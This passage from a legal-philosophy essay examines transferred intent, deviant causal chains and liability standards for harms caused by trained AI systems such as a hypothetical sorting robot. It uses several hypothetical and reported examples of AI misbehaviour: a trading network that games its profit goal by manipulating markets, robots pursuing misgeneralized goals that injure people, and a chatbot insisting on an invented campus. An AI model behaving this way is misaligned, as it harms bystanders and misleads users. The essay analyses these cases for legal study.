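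Lawyers usually treat an odd route to harm as a problem about causation, and ask whether the defendant's act was a close enough cause. Section 2.03 treats it as a question about his guilty state of mind, namely whether his purpose still counts in view of what happened. Most American states have not adopted this approach, and some of those that have list a further consideration. New Jersey's statute, in Justia's *Causal relationship between conduct and result*, also excludes results that depend too much on "another's volitional act," and the commentary published by the Hawaii State Legislature describes the same addition. This addition would probably exclude a killing by a second assassin who was woken by the defendant's missed shot.

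Bernstein argues that the law leaves the effect of an unplanned route unsettled, and she classifies such routes to show what the law is missing. A chain is "process-similar" if the harm happens through the sort of process the agent planned, and "process-divergent" if it does not. A chain in which a second assassin's bullet replaces the first assassin's is process-similar, whereas one in which a stampede replaces a gunshot is process-divergent. Outcomes can also be similar or divergent. If Jane adds slow poison to Jacintha's toothpaste, but Jacintha chokes to death on the toothpaste first, the intended victim dies, but a different sort of death.

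These differences don't matter under the basic legal tests, which require only that the result would not have happened without the defendant's act and that he had the guilty state of mind when he acted. The first assassin meets both conditions, so he seems to have committed a completed murder, although Bernstein thinks he is guilty only of an attempt. Measuring how closely the route matched the plan would not help either. The first assassin's victim died of a gunshot, very much as he had intended, yet it still seems wrong to count the killing as his. Jane, on the other hand, seems guilty of murder when she shoots at Jacintha and the bullet bounces off a slab of marble before killing Jacintha, even though Jane did not plan that route.

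Asking whether the harm was foreseeable does not settle the matter either. Death is a foreseeable result of shooting at someone, so the question would have to be whether the route to the death was foreseeable, and in how much detail. Courts have disagreed about this in negligence cases. In *Bunting v. Hogsett*, a train driver jumped from his engine before a collision, which reopened the throttle and sent the engine into the plaintiff. The Pennsylvania Supreme Court ruled for the plaintiff, although nobody could have predicted this sequence. In *Mauney v. Gulf Refining Co.*, a woman fleeing a refinery fire tripped over a chair in her own bakery and miscarried, and the Supreme Court of Mississippi ruled against her.

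Bernstein also discusses the legal philosopher Douglas Husak's proposal to excuse defendants from results that are "too remote or accidental", a phrase from section 2.03 of the Model Penal Code. She objects that a rule excluding every deviant route would wrongly excuse Jane in the ricochet case. But the Code excludes only routes that are too remote or accidental to have a just bearing on the defendant's liability, and a jury could decide that a stampede meets that description and a ricochet does not. Her example is a better objection to definitions that simply require the causal chain to be non-deviant.

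But she is right that the wording does not tell a jury how remote is too remote. Any killer can also claim that he did not mean the death to happen that way, and a court would then need evidence of how detailed his plan was. The D.C. Criminal Code Reform Commission's *Advisory Group Memo 35* proposed a somewhat more definite test, which requires the result to be "reasonably foreseeable in its manner of occurrence." So lawmakers have sometimes addressed how the harm came about, but they have mostly left a judgment of degree to the jury. Philosophers' more careful tests for deviance also depend on such judgments.

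### Fiction, plain reading or mistake

Even in the simplest cases, lawyers disagree about what the doctrine of transferred intent does. In *Accidentally Killing on Purpose*, Tomlin (2022) sets out a puzzle from Husak. Smith shoots at Black, misses and kills White. Suppose that murder means killing a human being intentionally, so that Smith is a murderer only if there is someone he killed intentionally. He did not kill Black, and he did not kill White intentionally, so he is not a murderer. Most people think that he is, and the doctrine lets a court find that he is.

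Lord Mustill thought the doctrine of transferred malice relied on a fiction. He wrote that a court that treats malice toward one person as malice toward another creates a new malice that never existed. He was willing to keep the fiction because it yields "rough justice" in particular cases, but he would not base any new law on it.

Other lawyers think the courts need no fiction, because murder requires only an unjustified killing together with an intention to kill or seriously injure a person. This definition does not require the two people to be the same. On this plain reading, Smith intended to kill a person and did. The reading also explains *Pembliton*, since the offense there required an intention toward property, or at least recklessness about it, and the jury had found neither. But the reading needs some further link between the intention and the death. In one of Bernstein's cases,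 Jane plans to kill Jacintha with a hatchet, and on her way to buy it she accidentally runs over and kills a pedestrian. She intended to kill a person and did, but she was not yet carrying out her plan. For murder, the killer should at least have been acting on the intention when doing what caused the death. Husak rejects the plain reading, which he calls the "impersonality doctrine."

Most German criminal lawyers think Smith should not be guilty of murdering White. They call his case *aberratio ictus*, a blow that goes astray, and would convict him of attempting to kill Black and, if he was careless, of negligently killing White. If Smith had mistaken White for Black and aimed at him, they would convict Smith of an intentional killing, because he hit the person he was aiming at.

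Husak also wants to abandon the doctrine, but he thinks Smith should receive a murderer's sentence. He argues that judges should sentence people according to how culpable they were and how much harm they did, and that a would-be killer who accidentally kills someone else is as culpable as an ordinary murderer and does as much harm. Tomlin replies that the sentence is not all that matters. In England and Wales, attempted murder and manslaughter can both carry a life sentence, so a judge could often punish Smith as a murderer without the doctrine, but English courts keep it. People also care about the name of the crime, and Husak's opponents want a court to punish Smith for murder, not just as severely as a murderer.

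Tomlin then uses the point about names to argue against the doctrine. If the court convicts Smith only of murdering White, its verdict leaves out Black, who was also a victim because Smith tried to kill him. The court in effect uses the crime against Black to convict Smith of a different crime against White. It could convict Smith of both murdering White and attempting to murder Black, but then it would be counting a single intention twice. H2O's *Transferred Intent*, a teaching note for law students, treats the possibility of convicting on both charges as an open question under all the main American approaches.

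An appeal to luck does not justify transferred intent. Suppose one gunman shoots at Black and kills him, while exposing White to a 25% risk, and another shoots at Black in the same way but kills White. Convicting them of different crimes seems unfair, since only luck separates them. But a third gunman who shoots in the same way and hits nobody also differs from them only by luck, and he is guilty only of an attempt. Anyone who thinks the law needs transferred intent has already accepted that the law may treat people differently because of results they did not control.

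The doctrine has a practical use in ordinary murders. Without it, a man who shot one of two people standing together could claim that he had been aiming at the other, and prosecutors might find this hard to disprove. Tomlin accepts this but does not think it a good reason to call Smith a murderer, because the law's treatment of Smith would then depend on how hard it is to convict somebody else.

The disagreement depends on why intentions make harm worse. The philosopher Warren Quinn held that people have a right not to be pressed into the service of other people's purposes. If this is what is wrong with intentional harm, it matters greatly who the target was, and Smith's plan for Black does not make what he did to White worse. If a bad intention is instead an independent reason to blame someone, Smith may well be as blameworthy as a murderer. But then it is hard to see why the intention has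 to match the harm, and why a court should not combine an intention to kill with a broken window.

None of these theories holds that Smith actually intended White's death. Defenders of the fiction say openly that he did not, and on the plain reading it makes no difference whether he did. So even when the doctrine makes someone guilty of an intentional crime, it does not follow that he intended what happened to the person he hurt.

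### Designers with a harmless objective

The designers of the sorting robot did not want to hurt anyone, so a court has no wrongful intention to transfer. On the fiction view, a court can pretend that an intention to harm one person concerned another, but only if the original intention was real. On the plain reading, the crime requires an intention to injure a person, which the designers lacked. German lawyers would look for an attempt, but the designers did not attempt any crime.

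One could try to avoid this result by substituting the person in the red jacket for the crate. Lord Mustill described the doctrine as treating the actual victim as if he had been the intended victim from the start. The designers intended the robot to crush its targets, so if the person takes the crate's place, the designers seem to have intended the robot to crush a person.

The argument fails because the crate was not a victim. The designers intended to dispose of spoiled food that the company had every right to destroy, so crushing it would have wronged nobody. Even if the crate had belonged to someone else, under *Pembliton* an intention to damage property does not count as an intention to injure a person. Besides changing the victim, the substitution replaces a lawful aim with an unlawful one and damage to an object with injury to a human being. Lord Mustill refused to transfer intent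 twice, even in the case of a man who had stabbed someone.

Sir Edward Coke, the most influential English legal writer of the seventeenth century, would have allowed much more. He wrote that if a man shoots at a deer to steal it, and his arrow glances off and kills a boy hidden in a bush, he is guilty of murder because his act was unlawful. He thought the same of someone who shot at another man's hen. In *Pembliton*, Justice Blackburn mentioned the deer and asked, "can anyone say that ruling would be adopted now?" Lord Mustill explained that people came to find Coke's rule morally odious, and Parliament abolished what was left of it in England in 1957. The designers have a better case than the deer thief, who was committing a crime. They may have been careless or reckless about people in the warehouse, but a court can find those separate faults without transferring intent.

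Another suggestion is that the designers' intention transfers from the specified objective to the learned goal. But when Latimer's intention transferred, he was still held liable for what he had wanted to do, which was to wound someone. The designers never wanted the system to pursue "compact red things". To attribute that goal to them, a court would have to change the content of their intention, and nothing in the cases supports that.

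The security robot that learned to disable anyone who moves at night is a closer case. Its designers rewarded it for disabling intruders, so they did intend harm of the kind the injured cleaner suffered. Like the terrorist with the bomb, they intended to harm a whole class of people, but the cleaner was not an intruder and so was outside that class. A court would therefore have to transfer the intention to the cleaner, which it could do only if the intention was wrongful. If the law permits that much force against intruders, the designers would have had a defense for injuring one, and they could argue that the defense should transfer along with the intention.

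Tomlin cites Shachar Eldar, who objects that applying such defenses without reservation to the actual victim ignores the undeserved harm that person suffered. Eldar's objection is convincing for the cleaner, who did nothing that would justify force. But it does not show that the designers intended an unlawful injury. If they reasonably meant the robot to use only lawful force, their fault lies in how they trained and tested it. People who train a system to hurt others unlawfully cannot say this, and the doctrine could make them guilty of an intentional crime against whoever the system attacks when its goal misgeneralizes.

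### The owner who sends the robot after his rival

In the third version of the sorting robot case, the owner acts on his wish for his rival to get hurt. The designers believe that the robot recognizes spoiled food and have told him so. He secretly smears rotten fruit on the back of the rival's gray coat and starts the robot in the aisle where the rival is working, intending it to injure him. The robot passes the rival, goes for a stranger in a red jacket, and injures her.

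The doctrine applies here much as it did to Latimer. The owner acted on a wrongful intention to injure a person, and his act injured a person. He would be guilty of intentionally injuring the stranger. In England, if she died and he had meant the rival serious harm, he would be guilty of murdering her. He would also be guilty of attempting to injure the rival. He could not defend himself by pointing out that rotten fruit has no effect on this robot, at least under the Model Penal Code's definition of an attempt, which Bernstein quotes. That definition judges his conduct by the circumstances as he believed them to be.

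One might object that the route to the harm has changed as well as the victim. Latimer's belt landed near where he swung it, whereas the robot found the stranger by a feature that played no part in the owner's plan. On the Delaware wording, this matters only if the route is part of the "result," and the result was an injury from the robot's arm, as the owner intended. If a court did count the route, it would ask whether the injury was too remote or accidental. A jury would probably say no, because the owner sent a powerful machine to hurt someone in that aisle and it hurt someone there a moment later. In New Jersey or Hawaii, he could argue that the injury depended on another's volitional act, which raises the separate question of whether the robot's part breaks the causal chain.

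Changing a few details of the story changes the owner's position.

| What the robot does | What departs from the plan | What the owner is guilty of |
|---|---|---|
| It injures a stranger in a red jacket | The victim | Intentionally injuring the stranger, by transferred intent |
| It injures the rival, who is wearing a red scarf | How it found him | Intentionally injuring the rival, unless the route was too remote or accidental |
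| It wrecks a visitor's red forklift | The kind of harm | Attempting to injure the rival, but not intentional damage |
| It goes for a red crate and knocks over a shelf, which falls on the rival | Nearly the whole route | An attempt at least; the completed crime depends on the jury |

The scarf brings the case back to deviant causal chains, since the fruit did nothing and the owner got the result he wanted for a reason he knew nothing about. Lumer asks whether an agent would have gone ahead if he had known about the complication. That question counts against this owner, who would have been pleased to learn that the scarf would work. Unlike the owner who started the robot in the vague belief that accidents happen around machinery, he had a definite plan for the robot to attack his rival, and it did. In Bernstein's terms, both the process and the outcome were similar to what he planned, so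 his case is closer to the ricochet than to the stampede.

Under *Pembliton*, the owner's intent does not transfer to the forklift, because he meant to injure a person and the robot damaged a machine. He could be guilty of an offense against the forklift's owner if he was reckless about damaging property, but his malice toward the rival cannot substitute for that recklessness. If section 2.03 applied, its exceptions would not cover the forklift either, because they extend to a different victim or the same kind of harm, and damaging a forklift is too different from injuring a person.

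The owner's wrongful intention must also have motivated the act that caused the harm. Suppose the robot was already on its usual evening round, and all he did was smear fruit on his rival's coat. The robot would have gone for the stranger's red jacket even without the fruit. The owner tried to injure his rival, but nothing he did in the attempt contributed to the stranger's injury, so a court has no harm to attach his intention to. Starting the robot earlier that evening did contribute, but he did that to sort crates.

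If the owner had known what the robot had learned, he could have given his rival a red jacket instead of using the fruit, and the injury would have been intentional in the ordinary way. If he had sent the robot into a crowd without caring which person in red it injured, he would have been like the man who fires into a crowd, and again transferred intent would be unnecessary. Transferred intent matters only when the learned goal is not the one he was relying on. Even then, the owner can truthfully say that he never meant to hurt the stranger, though this is a weak excuse for someone who meant to hurt another person in the same way.

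His guilt does not extend to the people who made the robot. Transferred intent moves an intention from one victim to another but leaves it with the person who had it. Designers who sold the robot without knowing of his plan are like Saunders's wife, who handed her daughter the apple without knowing it was poisoned. But if one of them had known what he wanted and helped him set up the robot, she could be guilty of an intentional crime against a stranger neither of them had thought about. On the reasoning in *Gnango*, transferred malice applies to helpers too.

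## The view that intention is the wrong test

A person injured by a machine whose makers and owner all meant well has no claim based on transferred intent. Those who think intention is the wrong test accept this and ask instead whether the people who made and used the machine were careful enough.

### Risky agents without intentions

Many legal rules make liability depend on what a person intended or knew. If programs have no intentions or knowledge, a company might escape these rules by replacing an employee with a program. Ayres and Balkin (2024), in *The Law of AI is the Law of Risky Agents Without Intentions*, propose a way to prevent this. They hold that AI programs, at least those that existed in 2024, do not have intentions as humans do, and that responsibility always lies with people. They compare a program to a legal agent, someone who acts on behalf of another person. An employer,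 for example, is often liable for what an employee does at work, and also for training or supervising the employee carelessly. Ayres and Balkin think that using a program instead of a person should not reduce the care anyone owes to others.

Courts already have two ways of dealing with people, whose minds they cannot read, and corporations, which have no minds. They can ascribe an intention regardless of what the defendant actually thought, or they can set a standard of behavior and ignore intention, as they do in negligence cases. Ayres and Balkin want courts to do both. A court would presume that a program intends the reasonable and foreseeable consequences of its actions. Where an offense would require purpose, knowledge or recklessness if a human committed it, the people who design, maintain and use the program would instead have to meet a standard of reasonable care.

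Their main example is defamation. Someone asks a language model to list a man's crimes, and the model invents some. If the man is a public figure, American law requires him to prove "actual malice", meaning that the publisher knew the statement was false or recklessly disregarded whether it was. That test makes no sense for the model. Ayres and Balkin compare the model to a defectively designed product rather than a careless journalist, because the model does no research. They ask whether its designers took reasonable care in choosing the training material, testing the model and filtering its output. A warning to users would not excuse a careless design.

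In the sorting robot case, the court would ask whether reasonable designers would have trained it only on spoiled crates with red tags and then let it work near people. It would not matter that nobody chose the goal "compact red things", and the court would not have to decide whether a robot can intend anything.

Ayres and Balkin argue that judging people by their actual state of mind, though less convenient than applying a standard of care, protects their liberty. In *Counterman v. Colorado* (2023), a case about online threats, the US Supreme Court required prosecutors to show that the defendant understood that he was frightening people, because speakers who feared a mistaken conviction would censor themselves. This reason does not apply to a program, which has no liberty to protect and does not censor itself for fear of punishment.

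This argument is weaker than it looks, because a program does not pay damages or serve a sentence. The liability falls on its designers and users, who can lose their liberty and be frightened out of useful work. A good reply for civil claims is that people who make dangerous things already have to take reasonable care. The proposal is harder to accept in criminal law, because a designer could be guilty, through mere carelessness, of an offense that requires intention when a person commits it directly.

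### When nobody can read the machine

Bathaee (2018), in *The Artificial Intelligence Black Box and the Failure of Intent and Causation*, reaches a similar conclusion by a different argument, which concerns evidence of what people intended. An ordinary program's instructions often show what its author wanted. In *United States v. Coscia*, a programmer testified that a trader had asked for software that would act "like a decoy". The software placed large orders designed to avoid being filled, and the testimony helped to convict the trader of "spoofing", or misleading the market with orders he meant to cancel. A trained network's instructions can't be read for intent in this way, because no person wrote them.

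Bathaee imagines a designer who gives a network market data and a Twitter account and trains it to make a profit. The network learns to place and withdraw orders rapidly and to repost news stories before and after it trades. When a share price collapses within seconds and the network profits, investors sue the designer for fraud. The designer answers truthfully that he asked only for profit and does not know what part the reposts played. Fraud requires a guilty state of mind, so the claim will probably fail. Legal causation often depends on what a defendant could have foreseen, and the designer could not foresee a strategy that he still does not understand.

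The trading network is a case of specification gaming, since it was trained to earn a profit and did so by manipulating the market. The sorting robot is easier to investigate. Bathaee distinguishes "strong" black boxes, whose decisions nobody can reconstruct even afterwards, from "weak" ones, which investigators can probe to learn roughly which inputs matter most. A few trials with painted crates would show that the robot goes by color. An expert could therefore tell a court what the robot had learned, and the dispute would be about what the designers should have discovered before the accident.

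Bathaee proposes to adjust the tests according to how transparent a system is and how closely people supervise it. If people supervise a system they can understand, courts can apply the usual tests of intent. If they rely on a system they cannot understand, their reliance is evidence about their state of mind and may amount to willful blindness. If a transparent system works unsupervised, the court would ask whether its creator or user was negligent in testing, constraining or monitoring it, as it would with an employer who trained an employee badly. If an opaque system works unsupervised, its creator or user would bear the risk.

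The robot's designers would probably fall under this last rule. The court would ask whether injury was a foreseeable consequence of letting such a machine run by itself when nobody knew how it chose its targets, rather than whether the designers could have foreseen an attack on a person in a red jacket. Bathaee describes this as a question of "conceivability, not foreseeability". The test can cover harm from an unforeseen goal, but it excludes very little, because almost any injury by a powerful machine is conceivable. Bathaee accepts that in the most dangerous settings his rule would work like strict liability, which requires no fault.

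### What the designers would have to have known

Intention and strict liability are the two ends of a scale. *Negligence Failures and Negligence Fixes* (Giannini and Kwik 2023) discusses accidents with self-driving cars using the Model Penal Code, which recognizes four levels of fault above strict liability. Each level sets a different condition for finding the designers at fault when the sorting robot injures someone.

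| Level | State of mind required | What this means for the designers |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | They want the result | They wanted the robot to injure someone |
| Knowledge | They are almost certain of the result | They knew that it went for red things, that someone in red would come within reach, and that nothing would stop it |
| Recklessness | They are aware of a substantial and unjustifiable risk and take it | They realized that it might attack people and released it anyway |
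| Negligence | They are unaware of such a risk, but a reasonable person would have noticed it | They overlooked the red tags, or never tested the robot near people |
| Strict liability | None | The robot injured someone |

Acting purposely requires less knowledge of the machine than acting knowingly, the next level of culpability. A designer who wants the robot to hurt someone can act purposely even if she has only a faint hope that it will. If she does not want anyone hurt, a court can find that she knew the accident would happen only if she knew nearly everything about it in advance.

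Under the *Restatement (Second) of Torts*, an influential summary of American tort law, someone who goes ahead knowing that a result is "certain, or substantially certain" to follow is treated as if he had desired it. The dentist therefore counts as intending her patient's pain, which extends the legal meaning of intention beyond what philosophers usually mean by it. The rule would also apply to a designer who knew all three facts in the table. It should not apply to a company merely because it has sold ten thousand robots and is nearly sure that one of them will hurt somebody. Otherwise, every carmaker would intend the deaths of some of its customers. Ayres and Balkin cite the rule to show that courts presume people intend the consequences of their actions. But the rule concerns a person who actually knows what will happen, so it gives little support to the presumption that a program intends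 whatever was foreseeable.

Recklessness is more plausible for real designers. How easily a court finds it depends on how specific their awareness must be. Giannini and Kwik point out that a driver might foresee killing a particular family, hitting some pedestrian, or only that something might go wrong. Anyone who knows the CoinRun experiments is aware that something might go wrong with a learned goal. If that were enough, every failure of such a machine would be a crime, because every machine fails sometimes. Giannini and Kwik contrast AI with a car that has defective brakes. The car's owner can know what will happen without understanding hydraulics, but a failing AI system could in theory do a limitless range of things. This is more true of a general-purpose assistant than of a robot with one arm and a compactor. Designers who know that such a robot will work among people can see that it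 may injure one of them, even if they don't know what would trigger it.

Many European legal systems would classify the same designers differently. They recognize only intention and negligence, so conscious risk-taking has to count as one or the other. Someone who foresees a possible harm and accepts it acts with *dolus eventualis*, a form of intention, while someone who foresees it but unreasonably trusts that it won't happen is consciously negligent. According to Giannini and Kwik, Dutch law requires a considerable chance of the harm for *dolus eventualis*, while German law requires only a chance. A designer who thought the robot might hurt someone, and was prepared to accept that, could therefore have injured the person intentionally under German law but only recklessly under the Model Penal Code.

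Most designers are not so callous, and the argument will usually be about negligence. Giannini and Kwik use the term "negligence failures" for cases where no one is liable under the usual ideas of risk, foresight and awareness. They argue that AI produces such cases partly because engineers train a system when they cannot write rules for everything it will meet, so some unpredictability is unavoidable. Responsibility is also spread among many people. A self-driving car might crash because of mischief by people who labeled its training data, an oversight by a programmer, lazy quality control, a faulty sensor and a board in a hurry. A human supervisor helps less than one would expect, because people who passively watch a machine stop paying attention and may have only a moment to react.

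An intention test also gives people an incentive not to find out what a learning system is doing. Rebecca Williams told a House of Lords committee that the less they know, the more easily they can deny liability. A standard of reasonable care reduces this incentive, because the court asks what they should have known. But some of the incentive remains, since nobody is negligent for failing to discover what no reasonable person could have discovered.

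The sorting robot's designers could hardly use that excuse, because they arranged the training and could have looked at the tags. The CoinRun experiments had already shown that varying the training helps, and mixing the tags would have been an easy precaution.

A more careful company might still fail to prevent an injury. Suppose its designers mix the tags, change the lighting and test the robot around dummies in clothes of every color. Rotting food gives off a little heat, which the robot's sensors detect, so the robot learns to compact things warmer than the surrounding air. It ignores the dummies, which are at room temperature, and injures the first living person it meets. A court might find that the designers should have tested it with something warm, but it might also reasonably find that they had done all that anyone could expect, in which case nobody was negligent.

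### Fault or strict liability

The person injured by the heat-seeking robot could still recover damages under strict liability, which does not depend on what anyone knew. Bathaee argues against strict liability as a general rule for AI. He says it is supposed to make people take precautions and buy insurance, and they can do neither sensibly if they cannot predict what will go wrong. It would also favor large companies, which can survive an unexpected claim.

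The argument about insurance is strongest for new kinds of system. Once many robots are at work, an insurer can set a premium from the number of injuries without understanding what any robot has learned. And if designers cannot predict an accident, the victim is even less able to. Ayres and Balkin mention a compromise, a US Senate bill introduced in December 2023 that would impose strict liability for certain securities violations involving AI unless the defendant had taken reasonable steps to prevent them. That exception brings the rule close to negligence with the burden of proof reversed.

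Recent laws and rulings have made different choices. California kept fault-based liability but removed one defense. AB 316 became law in October 2025, according to LegiScan's *CA AB316* (2025), and took effect on January 1, 2026, according to the law firm Baker Botts. It bars anyone who developed, modified or used an AI system from defending a civil claim by arguing that the system caused the harm autonomously. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's bill analysis, *AB 316 (Krell)* (2025), found no case where this defense had succeeded. It described Air Canada's attempt to argue that its website's chatbot was a separate legal entity after the chatbot misinformed a passenger about fares. A Canadian tribunal rejected the argument and ordered the airline to pay $812.02.

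The California Senate Judiciary Committee stressed that plaintiffs must still prove every element of their claims, which in an ordinary injury case include a lack of reasonable care. Business groups worried that the bill would exclude evidence about whether a harm was foreseeable, but the final text, reproduced in GovBuddy's *AB 316*, expressly allows it. In California, the sorting robot's designers could therefore not use the defense that the robot acted by itself. The heat-seeking robot's designers could still argue that nobody could have foreseen what it learned, which is the defense they would need.

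China's Hangzhou Internet Court considered the choice directly in a ruling that reports date to either December 2025 or January 2026. A user asked an AI app about a university, and it described a campus that did not exist. When the user corrected it, the app insisted it was right and promised to pay 100,000 yuan if it was wrong. The user sued the developer for 9,999 yuan. Zhejiang Fazhi Bao (2026) reported that the court held that an AI system is not a legal subject and cannot declare an intention, and that the app's promise did not count as the company's either. The court also classified the app's answers as a service, not a product, according to Sixth Tone, so the user had to prove fault and actual harm. The judges shared some of Bathaee's concerns, warning that strict liability could hinder innovation, as Digital Watch's *Chinese court limits liability for AI hallucinations* reports. Ivy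 Liang of the law firm Gowling WLG notes that neither side appealed.

The Hangzhou court settled the question of intention quickly and then asked whether the defendant had taken enough care, much as Ayres and Balkin recommend. Its reasoning may not extend to the sorting robot, which is clearly a product and injures people instead of misinforming them.

The European Union makes producers strictly liable for defective products. Under the European Parliament and Council's *Directive on liability for defective products* (2024), an injured person must prove that a product was defective and caused the damage, but not that anyone was at fault. The directive covers software, and courts judging whether a product is defective must consider the effects of its ability to keep learning. Member states have until December 9, 2026 to put it into national law, according to EU Monitor's *Directive 2024/2853*.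 Unless a member state decides otherwise, a producer is not liable if the scientific and technical knowledge of the time could not have revealed the defect, an exception that could matter for a novel learned goal.

### What a standard of care leaves out

One objection to judging people by reasonable care is that nobody would be punished for the injury the heat-seeking robot caused. But nobody would be punished under a test of intention either, since no person intended the injury. Giannini and Kwik defend the principle that only people with a guilty mind deserve punishment, and warn against finding scapegoats. If the designers did everything one could ask of them, it seems right to compensate the victim and send nobody to prison.

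A better objection is that some wrongs are defined by intention. Placing an order for shares and canceling it is usually lawful, but doing so to mislead other traders is spoofing. One court that Bathaee quotes said that the only sensible definition of market manipulation "focuses entirely on the intent of the trader". Lying also depends on intention. A recruiter who invents a university campus to attract applicants deceives them, but one who has misread a map does not, even if both use the same words. Carelessness doesn't explain the difference, since the liar may have been extremely careful. A court that asked only whether each had behaved reasonably might condemn both, but it would miss that the liar's wrong was deliberate deception.

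Ayres and Balkin can accept this where a human has the intention. They say that someone who prompts a model to produce defamatory material about a public figure acts with actual malice, whether or not the material is true. Their standard of care is for harms that no person aimed at. The remaining dispute is about systems that do on their own what would be a crime of intent if a person did it. *Law-Following AI* (2025) warns that AI agents will increasingly be able to do things that would be illegal if humans did them, and whether a human's action is illegal often depends on why the person did it.

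*The Phantom Agent* (Gervais and Nay, 2026) keeps a role for intention. It proposes a list of factors for deciding when a court should treat an AI system's conduct as intentional under a particular legal rule, without making the system a legal person. As the law firm Jones Walker explains, the paper separates legal status from how the law assigns intent and responsibility, and the people or companies behind the system could still be held responsible. *Operational Agency* (Mukherjee and Chang, 2026) likewise proposes a legal fiction for tracing culpability through AI systems.

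An approach like this could improve on a standard of care in the trading network case. If the network found a new way to mislead other traders each time someone blocked the old one, a court could call its conduct manipulation and not merely the result of careless design. The approach would add less in the sorting robot case. The robot persistently tried to compact red things, so even a court that attributed its aim to the company would not have found an aim to injure anyone. The security robot that learned to disable anyone who moves at night, however, did aim to injure the cleaner. Attributing that aim to the company would turn an accident its designers had tried to prevent into an intentional wrong, and a court would need a strong reason to do that when it could already find the designers negligent.

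## Whether a chain through a trained system carries or breaks a human's intention

Blaming an owner for sending a robot after his rival assumes that the owner's intention still counts after it has passed through a machine with its own goal. The four answers to who intended the harm differ partly over this assumption. If a trained system only carries out what people want, as a gun does, those people can be the ones who intended the harm. If it takes over from them, as a second gunman might, the system may have intended the harm, or nobody may have.

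### Acting through someone else's intentions

In 1979 Christopher Peacocke imagined a neurophysiologist who can read a patient's intentions from her brain. When she intends to raise her arm, he decides to stimulate the nerves that raise it. Her intention causes the movement she intended, and a different intention would have caused a different movement. The case therefore passes the sensitivity test, which the nervous climber fails. Peacocke still denied that she raises her arm intentionally, because a person has to be the originator of her own actions. He proposed that the chain from an intention to a movement must not run through another person's intentions.

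John Bishop thought this rule excluded too much. According to Buckareff's *Direct Manipulation Undermines Intentional Agency (Not Just Free Agency)* (2025), Bishop coined the word "heteromesial" in 1989, from the Greek for "other" and "middle", for chains that pass through a second agent's intentional actions. In Bishop's example, an assistant holds together the wires that connect a patient's nerves. He does this intentionally and could let go at any moment, but few people would deny that the patient moves her own arm.

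Bishop attributed the difference to feedback. Someone raising her arm normally receives signals about where it is and corrects the movement as she goes. In the assistant's case these signals reach the patient, but in the neurophysiologist's case they reach only the neurophysiologist. Bishop therefore added a condition to the sensitivity test that any feedback that reaches anyone's mind must reach the agent's. He called this the "Final Breakthrough" in defining intentional action.

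*Agential Systems and Basic Causal Deviance* argues that who receives the feedback does not explain why the case is odd. The neurophysiologist could pass the signals on to the patient, so that both had the feedback, and the case would seem just as odd. The patient might also get visual feedback from mirrors and false images and move as she intends only by accident. A 1963 experiment by T. I. Nielsen makes this more plausible. He showed people someone else's hand moving in step with their own, and they believed it was theirs. The paper also rejects Peacocke's rule as arbitrary, because a causal theory that lets intentions work through wires and nerves needs a reason to say they can't work through people.

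Buckareff's explanation depends on whose aims guide the process. Suppose surgeons replace a damaged part of a man's brain with a device that enables him to make decisions. The device is just a part of him, and his decisions are his own. But if a team of scientists manipulates his brain to guarantee that he decides to commit a murder, Buckareff holds that he has not intentionally decided anything, because the scientists guided the process to the end they wanted. If they had instead pledged always to help him achieve his own goals, they would be like the device, although they would share responsibility for what he did. The same reasoning applies if a machine takes the scientists' place. If it carries out the man's intentions only when they match its designer's, it implements the designer's intentions by proxy.

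A misgeneralized goal serves neither the user's aim nor a hidden aim of the designer. For example, a trained controller might read signals from a paralyzed woman's brain and move a robotic arm for her. Her cup was always on the right during training, so the controller learned to reach right whenever she wanted something. One day the cup is on the left, and the arm swings right and hits a nurse. That movement did not serve the woman's aim, and nobody gave the controller the goal of reaching right.

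She plainly did not hit the nurse intentionally. In the training sessions, she did intend to take the cup, and the arm took it. But the arm would have made the same movement if she had wanted something on her left, so her success fails the sensitivity test in that respect. A learned goal can therefore weaken the link between a person's intention and its result even if the machine has no intentions.

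### Innocent agents and free ones

Peacocke and Bishop were discussing how people move their own bodies, but the owner of the sorting robot is trying to hurt someone with something outside his body. Criminal law has two rules for people who try to hurt someone through others.

The first concerns the innocent agent, someone who does not know what he or she is being used for. A person who harms a victim through an innocent agent is as guilty as if he had done it himself, as Saunders was when his wife unknowingly gave their daughter the poisoned apple. The person using the agent can be guilty even if the agent departs from the plan. In *R v Michael* (1840), a mother who wanted her baby dead gave a nurse a bottle of laudanum and told her it was medicine. The nurse left it on the mantelpiece, and her five-year-old son gave the baby a fatal dose. The court upheld the mother's conviction for murder,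 although she had never involved the boy.

The second rule applies when the other person knows what he is doing. Blomberg (2023), in *How to Be Morally Responsible for Another's Free Intentional Action*, illustrates it with a case loosely based on *The Wire*. Stringer wants Mouzone dead. He knows that Mouzone murdered someone loved by Omar, who thinks the death was an accident. Stringer tells Omar the truth, knowing that Mouzone will die as a result with probability 0.8. Omar freely decides to kill Mouzone and does. Under the autonomy doctrine, Omar's free choice breaks the connection between Stringer's words and the death. Blomberg knows of no legal system that would hold Stringer liable.

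Blomberg does not think morality should follow the law here. He compares Stringer with a man who shoots at Mouzone himself, also with a 0.8 chance of killing him. Although Stringer only speaks while the other man pulls a trigger, each acts because he intends a death, which then comes about roughly as he intended and foresaw. Blomberg argues that this makes each of them fully to blame for the killing. Omar is fully to blame as well, because he and Stringer do not have to divide a fixed amount of blame. Blomberg allows that Stringer may not, strictly speaking, have killed anyone, but holds that he can still be to blame for a killing someone else carried out.

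In Bernstein's case, an assassin's missed shot wakes a second assassin. The first man had no idea that the second was there, so the killing did not happen "in roughly the way he intended." Blomberg's principle therefore does not make him blameworthy for it, even though he caused it and wanted his victim dead. The law reaches similar verdicts on him and Stringer, but on Blomberg's view their cases are very different.

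Some philosophers require more than a planned causal connection. Blomberg mentions David Atenasio, who thinks the first person must have authorized the second to act for him. Blomberg also mentions Daniel Story, who discusses cases where one person acts directly on another's intention and that intention continues to regulate what the second person does. Stringer meets neither condition.

The owner's robot is much more like Saunders's wife than like Omar. It does not know that the red thing is a person or that the owner wants anyone hurt, and it could not object to the plan if it did. In law it is not a person. Mukherjee and Chang compare AI systems with animals, which are property and cannot be defendants, so a victim has to sue the owner or keeper. A man who sets his dog on a rival cannot defend himself by pointing out that the dog wanted to bite. Similarly, the robot's owner would probably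 fail if he argued, under a statute like New Jersey's, that the injury depended on "another's volitional act", because "another" most naturally means another person.

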